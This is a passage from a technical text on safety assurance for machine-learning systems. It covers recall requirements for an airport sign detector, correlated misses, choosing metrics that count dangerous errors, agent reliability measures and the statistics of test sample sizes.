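If a detection in one of the 12 images were enough, a network that misses nearly half of all images would be good enough. Requiring a detection in all 12 would be stricter than using a single image. A required recall is therefore meaningful only together with the rule that combines the images, and a developer who changes the threshold after the safety assessment also has to change the required recall.

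### Misses that occur together

On paper, the vote allows a system to meet a much stricter limit with a comparatively small improvement in the network. If the hazard analysis led to a limit 100 times lower, 0.000002 missed signs per encounter, the miss rate permitted by the formula would fall only by about half, from 0.124 to about 0.06.

This trade-off depends on the misses being independent, and there is little reason to expect that they are. The 12 images show the same sign through the same camera, in the same light, within little more than a second. If glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. Pai agrees that the images are correlated and that the independence condition is not met. EASA, in a report with the company Daedalean, considers independent sampling crucial to performance guarantees for machine learning, both for the test data and for the data in operation.

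Two cases with invented figures show how much the assumption matters. In the first, misses are fully correlated within an encounter, so the network detects a sign in all 12 images or in none. If it misses 10% of signs, its miss rate per image is 0.1, which meets the requirement. But the vote has no effect because the 12 answers are always the same, so the system misses 0.1 signs per encounter, 500 times the limit.

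In the second, less extreme case, 2% of signs are so dirty or badly lit that the network misses them in every image. In the other 98% of encounters, misses are independent and the miss rate is 0.08. The average miss rate per image is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.08 = 0.0984, so the recall is 0.9016 and the network passes. The vote almost never fails in the ordinary encounters but always fails in the bad ones, so about 2% of encounters end with a missed sign, which is 100 times the limit. Improving the network on ordinary signs would raise its recall further but barely change this figure.

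Even modest differences between encounters can push the failure rate above the limit. Suppose the miss rate is 0.05 in half of all encounters and 0.15 in the other half, and misses are independent within each encounter. The average miss rate is 0.1, but the formula gives a failure rate of about 0.00034 per encounter, 1.7 times the limit. The encounters with a miss rate of 0.15 cause nearly all of these failures, because the probability of seven misses rises much faster than the miss rate.

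### How far Pai's reply goes

Pai replies that the binomial model serves only to set the requirements, and that developers must verify them by testing the finished system on correlated data instead. The paper lists ten requirements for this purpose, one of which directly limits missed signs to fewer than 0.0002 per taxi operation. A developer who followed this advice would reject the detectors in both constructed cases, because a large enough test of whole encounters would expose their flaws.

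The reply is sound for verification but weaker as a defence of the required recall. Pai argues that random misses lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, and concludes that the requirements describe the worst tolerable performance. But a network with fully correlated misses can have exactly the required recall and do far worse than one with random misses, so a recall of 0.9 per image is not sufficient for the safety objective.

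High recall isn't strictly necessary either. A network could always miss the first four images, when the sign is still small, and always recognise the other eight. Its recall would be only 67%, yet the vote would never fail. Whether the vote fails depends on how the misses are distributed over the encounters, which the average over images doesn't show.

Another of Pai's requirements comes closer to addressing the problem. It limits the share of misses in each set of 12 images to 0.187, which is the expected share plus one standard deviation. Taken literally, this allows two misses per encounter but not three, so it would catch every sign that the network misses completely. But it would also reject good systems. A network that misses each image independently with probability 0.1 has three or more misses in about 11% of encounters, even though its vote fails at only a quarter of the permitted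 rate.

The required recall is still useful as a design target. Before developers pay to test whole encounters, it gives them a rough idea of how good the network should be, and that estimate is about right if the misses turn out to be nearly independent. But the evidence for certification has to come from whole encounters, which is much harder because developers then have to establish a failure rate of 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10.

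### The earlier derivation

Dmitriev and colleagues used the same budget but allowed a miss rate of up to 0.19 per image, with five detections enough to confirm a sign. According to Pai, they calculated this with the Poisson distribution, which describes counts with no fixed maximum, and acknowledged that the binomial distribution would be more precise. The binomial distribution is the better choice if the misses are independent, because 12 images can produce at most 12 misses. For a miss rate of 0.19 and a threshold of five detections, the binomial distribution gives a failure rate of about 0.0004 per encounter, twice the limit. The miss rate would have to be no higher than about 0.17 to stay within the limit at that threshold.

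Pai also corrects the fault tree. Dmitriev and colleagues treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function, and counted only needless alerts as malfunctions. Pai points out that an alert can fail to appear even when the camera, computer and cockpit display are all working, because the network hasn't recognised the sign. Pai therefore classifies a missing alert as a malfunction in the revised tree. The correction is useful for machine learning in general, since checking that every component is running would not reveal such a failure.

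Pai does not change the budgets, however, so the correction to the tree does not affect the numbers. The new distribution and the higher threshold do change the numbers, but they correct an error of only a factor of two. The constructed cases of correlated misses exceed the limit by factors of 100 and 500. A developer with limited time to improve such a derivation would do better to measure how misses cluster than to refine the formula.

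### The missing false alarms

In the revised fault tree, the budget of 0.0002 covers every malfunction of the sign detector, including confirming a sign that isn't there, but Pai's calculation assigns the whole budget to missed signs. Pai acknowledges that the requirements are more optimistic than they should be until the method also covers false detections and misclassifications. If false detections were allocated half of the budget, for example, the highest tolerable miss rate would fall from 0.124 to about 0.11. The test requirement of 0.1 would still be strict enough, but with less margin.

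False alarms also limit how far a developer can relax the vote. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the network wrongly detects a sign in 5% of images without one, and that these errors are independent. A rule that needs only one detection, which allows the high miss rate in the first row of the table, would raise a false alarm in 46% of sets of 12 such images. The rule that needs six would do so in about one set in 90,000.

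The objection about correlation also applies here. A red panel that looks like a no-entry sign in one image will probably look like one in the next, and the vote will then confirm the false detection. Pai excludes this case by assuming that the scene contains nothing the network could misclassify as a no-entry sign. That assumption would need its own evidence at a real airport. False alarms can also occur anywhere on the route, so their rate needs a different denominator from the missed-sign rate, such as the number of taxi operations or hours of taxiing.

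The limit on false alarms should depend on their effect. A needless alert distracts the crew. If the system also controlled the brakes, a false confirmation could stop the aircraft without warning, and the hazard analysis would have to classify that event separately.

### The parts of a complete claim

Pai's requirement that test recall be at least 0.9 has a limit and a definition of failure, but it counts images instead of encounters, and the sentence stating it gives no population or confidence level. A claim needs six parts for an assessor to check it against the hazard. For the sign detector, they could be as follows, with the population, confidence level, and visibility and camera conditions invented for the example.

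| Part | Example for the sign detector |
|---|---|
| Population | Encounters with no-entry signs, drawn at random from a year of flights at the approved airports |
| Demand | One approach to one sign |
| Definition of failure | The system does not confirm the sign within the window of 12 images |
| Limit | Fewer than 0.0002 failures per demand |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Conditions | Taxi speed of at most 30 knots, visibility of at least 500 metres, the specified camera in working order |

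The conditions describe the ODD and the population describes the operating distribution, so the claim needs both.

Failure needs a careful definition when a model predicts a quantity, because almost every prediction is slightly wrong. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis written with the helicopter maker Leonardo, proposes the exceedance rate for such models, which is the share of predictions with an error above a set threshold. For a model that estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line, the hazard analysis would have to determine how many metres of error are dangerous. The exceedance rate could then replace the miss rate in the claim. The average error would be unsuitable because it can be small even when a few errors are large enough to cause an accident.

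The limit depends on assumptions, some of which belong among the conditions. The figure of 0.0002 assumes that the aircraft meets an average of two no-entry signs per flight. At an airport where it meets eight, the same detector would use four times the budget for a flight. The figure also assumes that pilots look for signs themselves, which would not be true of a version for aircraft without pilots.

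A higher taxi speed can invalidate the rest of the derivation. At 35 knots, the aircraft needs about 81 metres for the pilot's reaction and braking, instead of 66. Detection begins at 85 metres, which leaves only about four metres, enough time for about two images. The vote needs six detections, so the alert would come too late even if the network's recall were unchanged.

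## Choosing a metric that counts the dangerous errors

In the claim for the sign detector, a failure is a whole encounter that ends without a confirmed sign, because that is the event the hazard analysis limits. Most standard metrics count something else. Gharib and Bondavalli, in *On the Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning Algorithms for Safety-critical Systems*, note that recall, precision and the F-score are commonly used in information retrieval, the field behind search engines, and argue that such measures give too little weight to wrong answers. This criticism is slightly overstated for recall, since one minus recall is the miss rate, but it is accurate for scores that combine different kinds of error in one number.

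### Alarms and classifiers

Take the construction-sign network from the confusion matrix and an invented rival that makes the same number of errors on the same 10,000 images:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed signs | 10 | 30 |
| False reports | 30 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| F1 score | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Recall | 97.9% | 93.8% |
| Total cost, if a miss costs 100 and a false report costs 1 | 1,030 | 3,010 |

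Accuracy can't distinguish the two networks. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, can't either, because it weights misses and false reports equally. Yet B misses three times as many signs and, given the harm assumed for each type of error, does about three times as much harm overall.

Dividing the total cost by the number of images gives the expected cost, which is 0.103 per image for A and 0.301 for B. This metric makes the developer's priorities explicit, but the ratio of 100 to 1 is a judgement, and the result also depends on how common signs are. At this ratio, a network could also miss one more sign for every 100 false alarms it avoided without raising its expected cost, which a safety objective doesn't allow. A developer should therefore require systems to meet separate limits for misses and false alarms, and use expected cost only to choose among those that meet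 both.

The two limits interact because a classifier usually produces a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more signs but also raises more false alarms. Testers can account for this trade-off by measuring recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. They set the threshold so that, say, at most 1% of sign-free images trigger an alarm, and then measure recall.

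The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, so the area under it (AUC) doesn't depend on choosing one. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen image with a sign scores higher than a randomly chosen image without one. Suppose detector C scores 90% of signs above every sign-free image and the other 10% below all of them, so its AUC is 0.90. Detector D scores every sign above 92% of the sign-free images but below the remaining 8%, so its AUC is 0.92. If the false-alarm rate may not exceed 1%, C detects 90% of signs and D detects none. A deployed system runs at one threshold, and the AUC doesn't show how it performs there.

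Real classifiers can show a similar reversal. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested language models that flag unsafe text, with and without written reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning tended to raise accuracy, but for a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama-3-8B, it lowered recall at a 1% false-alarm rate from 40.0% to 13.8%. At its default threshold, the reasoning version caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. On one of the nine test sets, its recall dropped from 89% to zero when the researchers limited false alarms to 1%.

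Even a false alarm rate of 1% per image can be far too high, because a camera that delivers ten images a second would produce a false detection every ten seconds on average. The claim should therefore limit false alarms per hour of operation. The developer also has to fix the threshold before the final test, since the test data must not influence development.

### Tumours on a scan

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke et al., 2024) recommends a systematic procedure for choosing metrics in medical imaging, which more than 70 experts developed by consensus. Developers first describe their problem in a "fingerprint", a list of properties such as whether some confusions are worse than others and whether the structures of interest are small. They then follow decision trees from the fingerprint to suitable metrics. For classification, these include expected cost and sensitivity at a required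 specificity, which is the same as recall at a fixed false-alarm rate.

The fingerprint begins with the type of task, and choosing the wrong type can hide the dangerous errors. Suppose a patient has one tumour of 1,000 voxels, the three-dimensional pixels of a scan, and another of 20. The software outlines the large tumour perfectly and misses the small one. The Dice score, a common metric for outlines, is twice the overlap divided by the combined size of the predicted and true regions. Here it is 2 × 1,000 / (1,000 + 1,020), or 0.99, even though the software found only one of the two tumours, a per-tumour recall of 50%.

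If the harm comes from an untreated tumour, the task is detection and the claim should use recall per tumour. If a radiotherapy machine follows the outline, the position of the boundary also matters. A Dice score doesn't show whether the error is a thin layer all around the tumour or a bulge into a healthy organ, so *Metrics Reloaded* recommends adding a boundary-distance metric.

### Objects in the vehicle's path

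An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class and a confidence score. Benchmarks usually summarise the results as mean average precision (mAP), which testers compute in four steps:

1. They match boxes to real objects. The usual criterion is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together. A box counts as correct if its IoU is above a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.7.
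2. They sort all boxes of one class by confidence and go down the list, recalculating precision and recall after each box.
3. They compute the average precision (AP), which is the area under the resulting curve of precision against recall.
4. They average the AP over all classes.

With $P_n$ and $R_n$ for precision and recall after the *n*-th box, the third step is

$$AP = \sum_{n} (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

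Suppose a scene contains three cars and the detector outputs three boxes, of which the first and third are correct. Precision after each box is 1, 1/2 and 2/3, and recall is 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. The AP is 1/3 × 1 + 0 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.56. It is the same whether the undetected car is parked 50 metres away or heading straight for the vehicle. mAP also gives every class equal weight, so in a test with as many pedestrians as cars, missing a pedestrian in the vehicle's path lowers mAP about as much as missing a distant parked car.

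Some errors that lower mAP are harmless. *ROD-Dataset* (2026), a benchmark for systems that warn visually impaired or distracted pedestrians about obstacles, uses recall at a fixed confidence threshold as its main metric. A roughly placed box still triggers the warning, but it lowers the common version of mAP that averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The benchmark also reports recall for each class. People and cars make up 36.2% of its test objects, so a detector could miss every fire hydrant and still have high overall recall.

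For a car that brakes by itself, the position of the box matters, but IoU is a poor measure of it. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares two misplaced boxes for a truck ahead. Both have the same IoU, but one places the truck too far away, which could make the car brake too late. The paper's metric gives the full score only to a box that covers the truck from the car's point of view and is no farther away than the truck.

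### Weighting objects by danger

Other safety-oriented metrics change how much each object counts. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) takes the simplest approach, sorting objects by their risk of collision and reporting recall separately for each group. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give each object a weight from 0 to 1 instead. They use its distance *d*, the closest distance at which it would pass if neither vehicle changed its velocity, and the time until that moment. Each quantity gives a partial weight, which for the distance is

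$$\kappa_d = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d^2}{D^2}\right)$$

where *D* is the distance beyond which this partial weight is zero. The other two have the same form, and the total weight is

$$\kappa = 1 - (1-\kappa_d)(1-\kappa_r)(1-\kappa_t)$$

Safety-weighted recall is then, roughly, the share of the total weight that the detector finds.

The formula discounts vehicles that are driving away, but it still gives too much weight to some parked cars. In one of the paper's settings, the limits are 20 metres for both distances and 8 seconds for the time. A car parked 45 metres ahead, which the vehicle will pass in 5 seconds at a distance of 3 metres, then has partial weights of 0, 0.98 and 0.61. Its total weight is 0.99, almost as high as for a car on a collision course.

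Time to collision, the time until two objects meet if they keep moving as they are, has a different weakness. It identifies only objects on a collision course as critical, as *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb would not count, even though people can change direction at any moment. In *EPSM*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) therefore treat a pedestrian as fully critical within the distance the person could walk in four seconds, usually five to six metres. They also multiply criticality by the likely severity of a collision.

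In one simulated scene, a car approaches an intersection from the left and the detector misses it. The F1 score stays between 0.76 and 0.93, while the safety score for objects falls from 0.74 to 0.04 as the car gets closer. The researchers chose this scene to illustrate the difference and say the two kinds of score agree in most scenes.

A more direct approach is to check whether an error changes what the vehicle does. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) runs a path planner once with the real objects and once with the detected ones, and measures how much the two plans differ. Missing a car barely affects the score if the plan stays the same. But the score also depends on the traffic. Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, found that one detector's mAP was 0.53 over all scenes and 0.37 at night, yet its planner-based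 score was better at night. They suggest that quieter roads may make planning easier.

### When the ranking changes

Ceccarelli and Montecchi tested whether such weights would change the choice of detector. They ran nine detectors on the cars in nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and calculated a weighted AP for 1,500 combinations of the three limits. Weighted AP ranked the detectors differently from ordinary AP in 567 combinations when a detection had to lie within 0.5 metres of the car's true position, and in 1,425 when the tolerance was 4 metres.

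In one of the settings with the largest differences, the detector with the best ordinary AP dropped from first place to fourth in the weighted ranking, where only 0.0002 separated second place from fourth. Its lead in ordinary AP was also small, at 0.874 compared with 0.872 for the runner-up. Gaps this small might not recur in a new set of drives.

A metric that ranks detectors differently doesn't necessarily predict safety better, and the benefit of safety weighting seems to vary with the test. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) ran 16 detectors with the same driving software and counted collisions in a simulator. Ordinary AP had a correlation of 0.903 with the number of collisions. Two planner-based measures did worse, at 0.770 and 0.653, and AP weighted by inverse distance did best, at 0.955. Liao and colleagues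 found a larger gap, reporting only 0.699 for mAP and 0.925 for a score that includes their own metric. Schreier and colleagues warn that their results come from a single planner.

A high correlation across good and bad detectors also doesn't help much in choosing among the good ones. Guo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.93 between mAP and the planner-based score over all the detectors they compared, but only 0.47 among those with an mAP above 0.45.

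Weighted scores are useful during development because they reveal errors that an ordinary average hides. They are less suitable for a certified claim, since nobody can convert a weighted AP of 0.88 into a probability of collision. It is better to define the relevant objects in the hazard analysis, such as all pedestrians within the car's stopping distance and close to its path. The claim can then be an upper limit on the share of encounters in which the detector misses one of them.

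### Errors that have a size

For a model that predicts a quantity, such as an aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line, the exceedance rate is one of several metrics that a claim could use. Suppose 20 test approaches produce these errors in metres:

0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 2.5, 5.0

Suppose also that errors above 2 metres are dangerous. The last column of the table shows what happens if the largest error is 15 metres instead of 5.

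| Metric | Definition | Result | With a 15-metre error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | Sum of the errors divided by their number | 0.75 m | 1.25 m |
| Exceedance rate | Share of errors above 2 m | 10% | 10% |
| 90% quantile | Smallest value that at least 90% of errors do not exceed | 0.9 m | 0.9 m |
| CVaR at 90% | Mean of the worst 10% of errors | 3.75 m | 8.75 m |

The mean is well below the dangerous level, although one approach in ten exceeds that level. The 90% quantile also looks harmless, because both dangerous errors lie beyond it. A quantile is informative only if its level matches the permitted failure rate. For example, requiring the 99.99% quantile to be at most 2 metres is the same as allowing at most 1 error in 10,000 to exceed 2 metres.

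The exceedance rate fits harm that begins at a fixed point, such as the runway's edge, but it doesn't distinguish an error of 5 metres from one of 15. If the damage grows with the error, it helps to add the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the largest errors. In this list the CVaR depends on just two approaches, so a single unlucky test could change it a lot.

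A controller produces an error at every moment, and averaging over time can hide a brief, large one. If an aircraft is 0.2 metres off the centre line for 59 seconds and 5 metres off for one second, the mean over the minute is 0.28 metres. To catch such errors, testers can record the largest error in each approach and calculate the exceedance rate from those values. The direction of an error can matter too. A braking system that stops a metre early has the same absolute error as one that stops a metre late, but only the late stop may hit something.

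### Confidence that invites trust

Many systems report how confident they are, so that a person can check the doubtful cases. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort *N* answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's mean confidence $c_b$ with its accuracy $a_b$:

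$$ECE = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert a_b - c_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group *b*, so small groups have little effect on the ECE. Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers have a mean confidence of 90% and are correct 91% of the time. The other 50 have a confidence of 99% but are correct only 60% of the time. The ECE is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.39, or about 0.03, which looks good. If the operator lets the system act alone whenever its confidence is above 95%, it will act alone on exactly those 50 answers, 20 of which are wrong.

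Averaging over a group of answers can also hide overconfidence. Suppose a system gives many answers with 90% confidence, of which 80% come from clear weather and are always right, and 20% come from fog and are right half of the time. The group's accuracy is 90%, so its calibration error is zero, even though the system is overconfident by 40 percentage points in fog.

Good calibration doesn't mean that a system can identify its own errors either. A system that reports 80% confidence for every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers to check. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent language models, but on one of two benchmarks the models had become no better at giving their failures lower confidence than their successes.

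Gharib and Bondavalli propose two thresholds for using confidence safely. The system answers yes if the score is above the upper threshold, no if it is below the lower one, and makes no decision in between. They describe answers outside the middle band as sufficiently guaranteed to be correct, which is too optimistic for systems that make errors with high confidence. In experiments by Chegini and colleagues, reasoning pushed scores towards the extremes even when the answer was wrong. For one harmless text, the estimated probability that it was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned.

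A better metric for such a system is the error rate among the answers it acts on. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) uses a similar metric for a monitor that rejects images in which a detector is likely to miss people. Its main safety metric is recall for people in the accepted images, and it keeps the monitor's threshold fixed when the images become unusual. A monitor could still score well by rejecting nearly everything, so the claim must also include the share of cases rejected and what the vehicle does when a case is rejected.

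### Agents that must succeed every time

A language-model agent may complete a task once and fail when it tries again. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) observes that many studies report only the mean success rate, often from a single run. If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs and the runs are independent, the probability that eight runs in a row succeed is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The probability that all *k* runs of a task succeed is called pass^k. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, which here would be almost 100%. Pass@k is suitable when a programmer can check eight drafts and keep the best, but not when an agent makes payments.

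An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth also has a mean of 90%, but its pass^8 is 90% rather than 43%. Its operator can find the bad tasks and exclude them. For this reason, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that an agent solves always, sometimes or never. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, found persistent failure in one group of tasks, where 11 of 13 agents didn't get a single task right in all three attempts and the best agent got only 11% right in all three.

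Estimating pass^k takes many runs. *AgentWorld* (2026) uses the standard formula for *c* successes in *n* runs:

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With eight successes in ten runs and *k* = 8, the formula gives 1/45, or 2.2%, which the paper interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the true success rate were 80%, that chance would be 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The formula is correct on average over many repetitions, but with ten runs of one task it can only produce 0, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. Testers therefore need far more runs than *k*, or an average over many tasks. Interpreting the result in terms of users is also doubtful, since different users bring different tasks.

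Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks. The models were released over about two years, up to mid-2026, and included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Overall reliability rose only slightly in that time, with moderate gains in simulated customer service and hardly any on general assistant tasks. Agents often failed to repeat their successes, and many were sensitive to rewording of the instructions. The overall score weights several measures equally. An agent that fails every time gets a perfect score on one of them, outcome consistency, so the overall score has to be read together with the success rate.

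The time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, show how much the required reliability matters. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In late 2025 METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% horizon, 2 hours 42 minutes, but a slightly longer 80% horizon, 32 minutes. The estimates were very uncertain, and METR has since revised its task suite.

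METR derives both horizons from a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length. Extrapolating the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 to 99% success gives a horizon of about seven seconds, though the curve may well be wrong so far from its middle. A safety claim usually needs a reliability of 99% or much higher, and a 50% horizon provides almost no evidence about that range.

Success rates also leave out what happens when an agent fails. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity. Rabanser and colleagues do grade severity, and they keep safety out of their overall score because an average could hide that an agent causes catastrophic harm 1% of the time. But their separate safety score has a similar problem,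 because it multiplies the frequency of violations by their average severity. An agent with severe violations in 1% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one with minor violations in 4%.

A separate limit for each level of severity avoids this. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly recommends that testers set minimum results before the runs and not combine the metrics into one score.

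### From the harm to the metric

The table lists a suitable metric for each type of harm, along with figures that can look good while that harm is frequent.

| What causes the harm | Metric for the claim | Figures that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The system misses a hazard | Recall per demand at a fixed threshold, with a limit on false alarms | Accuracy, F1, AUC |
| A false alarm triggers an action, such as braking | False alarms per hour of operation | Accuracy, specificity per image |
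| Several kinds of error have tolerable but unequal costs | Expected cost | Accuracy, F1 |
| The vehicle fails to detect someone in its path | Recall per encounter for objects that the hazard analysis defines as relevant | mAP, overall recall |
| The software misses a small tumour | Recall per tumour | Dice score |
| An error crosses a fixed safety margin | Exceedance rate of the largest error per demand | Mean error |
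| The damage grows with the size of the error | CVaR, together with an exceedance rate | Mean error, a single quantile |
| Nobody checks a confident wrong answer | Error rate among the answers the system acts on, with the share it defers | Average calibration error |
| An agent fails on one of many repetitions | Success in all *k* runs of a task | Mean success, pass@k |
| An agent takes a rare but severe action | Rate of violations at each level of severity | Success rate, combined safety score |

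## How much test data a claim needs

Every metric is measured on a finite test, and a system can do well on a finite test by luck. A sign detector that confirms every sign in 100 encounters has a measured miss rate of zero, but a detector that misses one sign in 50 on average would also confirm all 100 about 13% of the time. Before accepting a claim that a detector misses at most 0.0002 signs per encounter, an assessor needs to know how high the true miss rate could still be, given the test result.

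### Tests with few or no failures

Let *p* be the true probability of failure per demand. If the demands are independent, the probability of *n* demands in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability has fallen to 5%. For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

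A hundred encounters without a miss show only that the miss rate is below about 3%. To show that it is below 0.02%, testers need 14,978 encounters without a miss, or about 7,500 flights at two no-entry signs per flight.

The 95% means that a detector whose true miss rate is at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean that a detector that passes is 95% likely to meet the limit, because that also depends on how likely the detector was to meet it before the test.

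A zero-failure test is also hard on good detectors. If the true miss rate is 0.00005, a quarter of the limit, the detector still has a 53% chance of missing at least one sign in 14,978 encounters. Testers can allow for some misses, but then they need more encounters:

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed for a limit of 0.0002 | Chance that a detector with a true rate of 0.00005 passes |
|---|---|---|
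| 0 | 14,978 | 47% |
| 1 | about 23,700 | 67% |
| 2 | about 31,500 | 79% |
| 5 | about 52,600 | 95% |

A developer who is confident in the detector can risk using the first row, while one who needs to avoid a failed test should plan for the last. The developer has to choose the row before testing begins. A tester who plans for no misses, but is willing to extend the test to 23,700 encounters and use the second row after one miss, would pass a detector exactly at the limit 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

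### Pai's sample size for images

Pai calculates a sample size for a different quantity, the network's miss rate per image. The network may miss 12.4% of images in service but only 10% in the test. Pai takes half of the difference, 0.012, as the largest acceptable gap between the measured rate $\hat{p}$ and the true rate *p*. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a gap larger than a tolerance ε in a test of *n* independent images:

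$$\Pr\left(|\hat{p} - p| > \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

If the right-hand side may be at most δ, solving for *n* gives

$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

With δ = 0.001 the logarithm is 7.6, and dividing it by 2 × 0.012² gives 26,393 images. The tolerance affects this number much more than δ does. Doubling the tolerance to the whole difference of 0.024 would reduce it to about 6,600, while raising δ tenfold to 0.01 would only reduce it to about 18,400. Pai picks 0.001 for δ because it has the same order of magnitude as the safety objective. That is a weak reason, since the objective limits how often an aircraft goes without an alert and δ limits how often a test gives a misleading result.

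In an earlier example, the classical generalisation bound required about 124 billion training examples for a gap of one percentage point. Hoeffding's inequality needs far fewer examples because the network is already fixed when the testers draw the images. The formula in this form therefore can't be used on the training data, to which the network has been fitted, although Pai suggests that it could be used to choose the size of both the training and test sets. Confusion about such bounds seems to be common. *MLEAP*, a 2024 project report for EASA by Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, lists it among the significant pitfalls of machine-learning development, and notes that some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with how well it generalises.

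Pai acknowledges that 26,393 is pessimistic and mentions the normal approximation to the binomial distribution as an alternative. Its sample size is

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p\,(1-p)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where *z* is 3.29 for a δ of 0.001. With a miss rate of 0.1, this gives about 6,800 images, roughly a quarter of Pai's figure.

Hoeffding's inequality requires more images than the normal approximation, but it avoids two assumptions. The normal approximation requires testers to guess the miss rate, which the test is supposed to measure. Results vary most when the rate is 50%, and allowing for that case would take about 18,800 images. The normal approximation is also inexact, whereas Hoeffding's inequality holds for every sample size and for any score with fixed limits, such as the overlap between two boxes. Testers mostly don't need this generality for a sign detector that either hits or misses. They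 can calculate an exact bound from the binomial distribution, which also needs no guess and requires about as few images as the normal approximation.

Hoeffding's inequality is close to useless for rare failures because it doesn't account for how little results vary when failures are rare. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate per encounter is below 0.0002 would take about 37 million encounters without a miss using Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 14,978 using the zero-failure rule.

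### Correlated images and repeated signs

All of these calculations require independent cases, including Hoeffding's inequality. Pai's 26,393 images would come from about 2,200 encounters if testers used all 12 images from each, and images from the same encounter resemble one another. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with the design effect. If each cluster contains *m* cases and the outcomes of two cases in a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is

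$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho}$$

With 12 images per encounter and a correlation of 0.5, the denominator is 6.5, so 26,393 images carry as much information as about 4,060 independent ones. Under the normal approximation, the uncertainty in the miss rate grows from 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points, which exceeds the tolerance of 1.2 that Pai wanted. Collecting more images of the same encounters would barely reduce this uncertainty. The testers could instead take one random image from each of 26,393 encounters, or count encounters from the start, as the safety objective requires anyway.

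Whole encounters can be correlated too. Suppose the test consists of 15,000 encounters with only 50 different no-entry signs, and the detector either always confirms a given sign or always misses it. The test then provides only 50 observations for predicting performance on signs at other airports, and the upper bound after a perfect result is about 6%. Testers should therefore identify the largest unit within which failures might repeat, such as a sign, an airport or a patient, and count those units.

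### Leakage and tuning

Dividing images at random leaks information about the test cases into training, because neighbouring images of one encounter end up in both the training and test sets. Suppose the network misses 15% of images from new encounters but only 1% from encounters it saw in training, and 40% of the test images are of the second kind. The measured miss rate is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 1%, or 9.4%, so the network passes a 10% limit that it should fail. A larger test with the same flaw would only make the assessor more confident in the wrong figure. Developers can prevent this by assigning whole encounters, or preferably whole airports, to one set before they extract any images. Belkacem and colleagues list unsuitable data splits among the common mistakes.

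A developer can also leak information by testing repeatedly. A detector exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the zero-failure test. If a developer submits 20 such detectors to independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The probability is different if 20 similar versions are tested on the same test set, but the best result is still partly due to luck.

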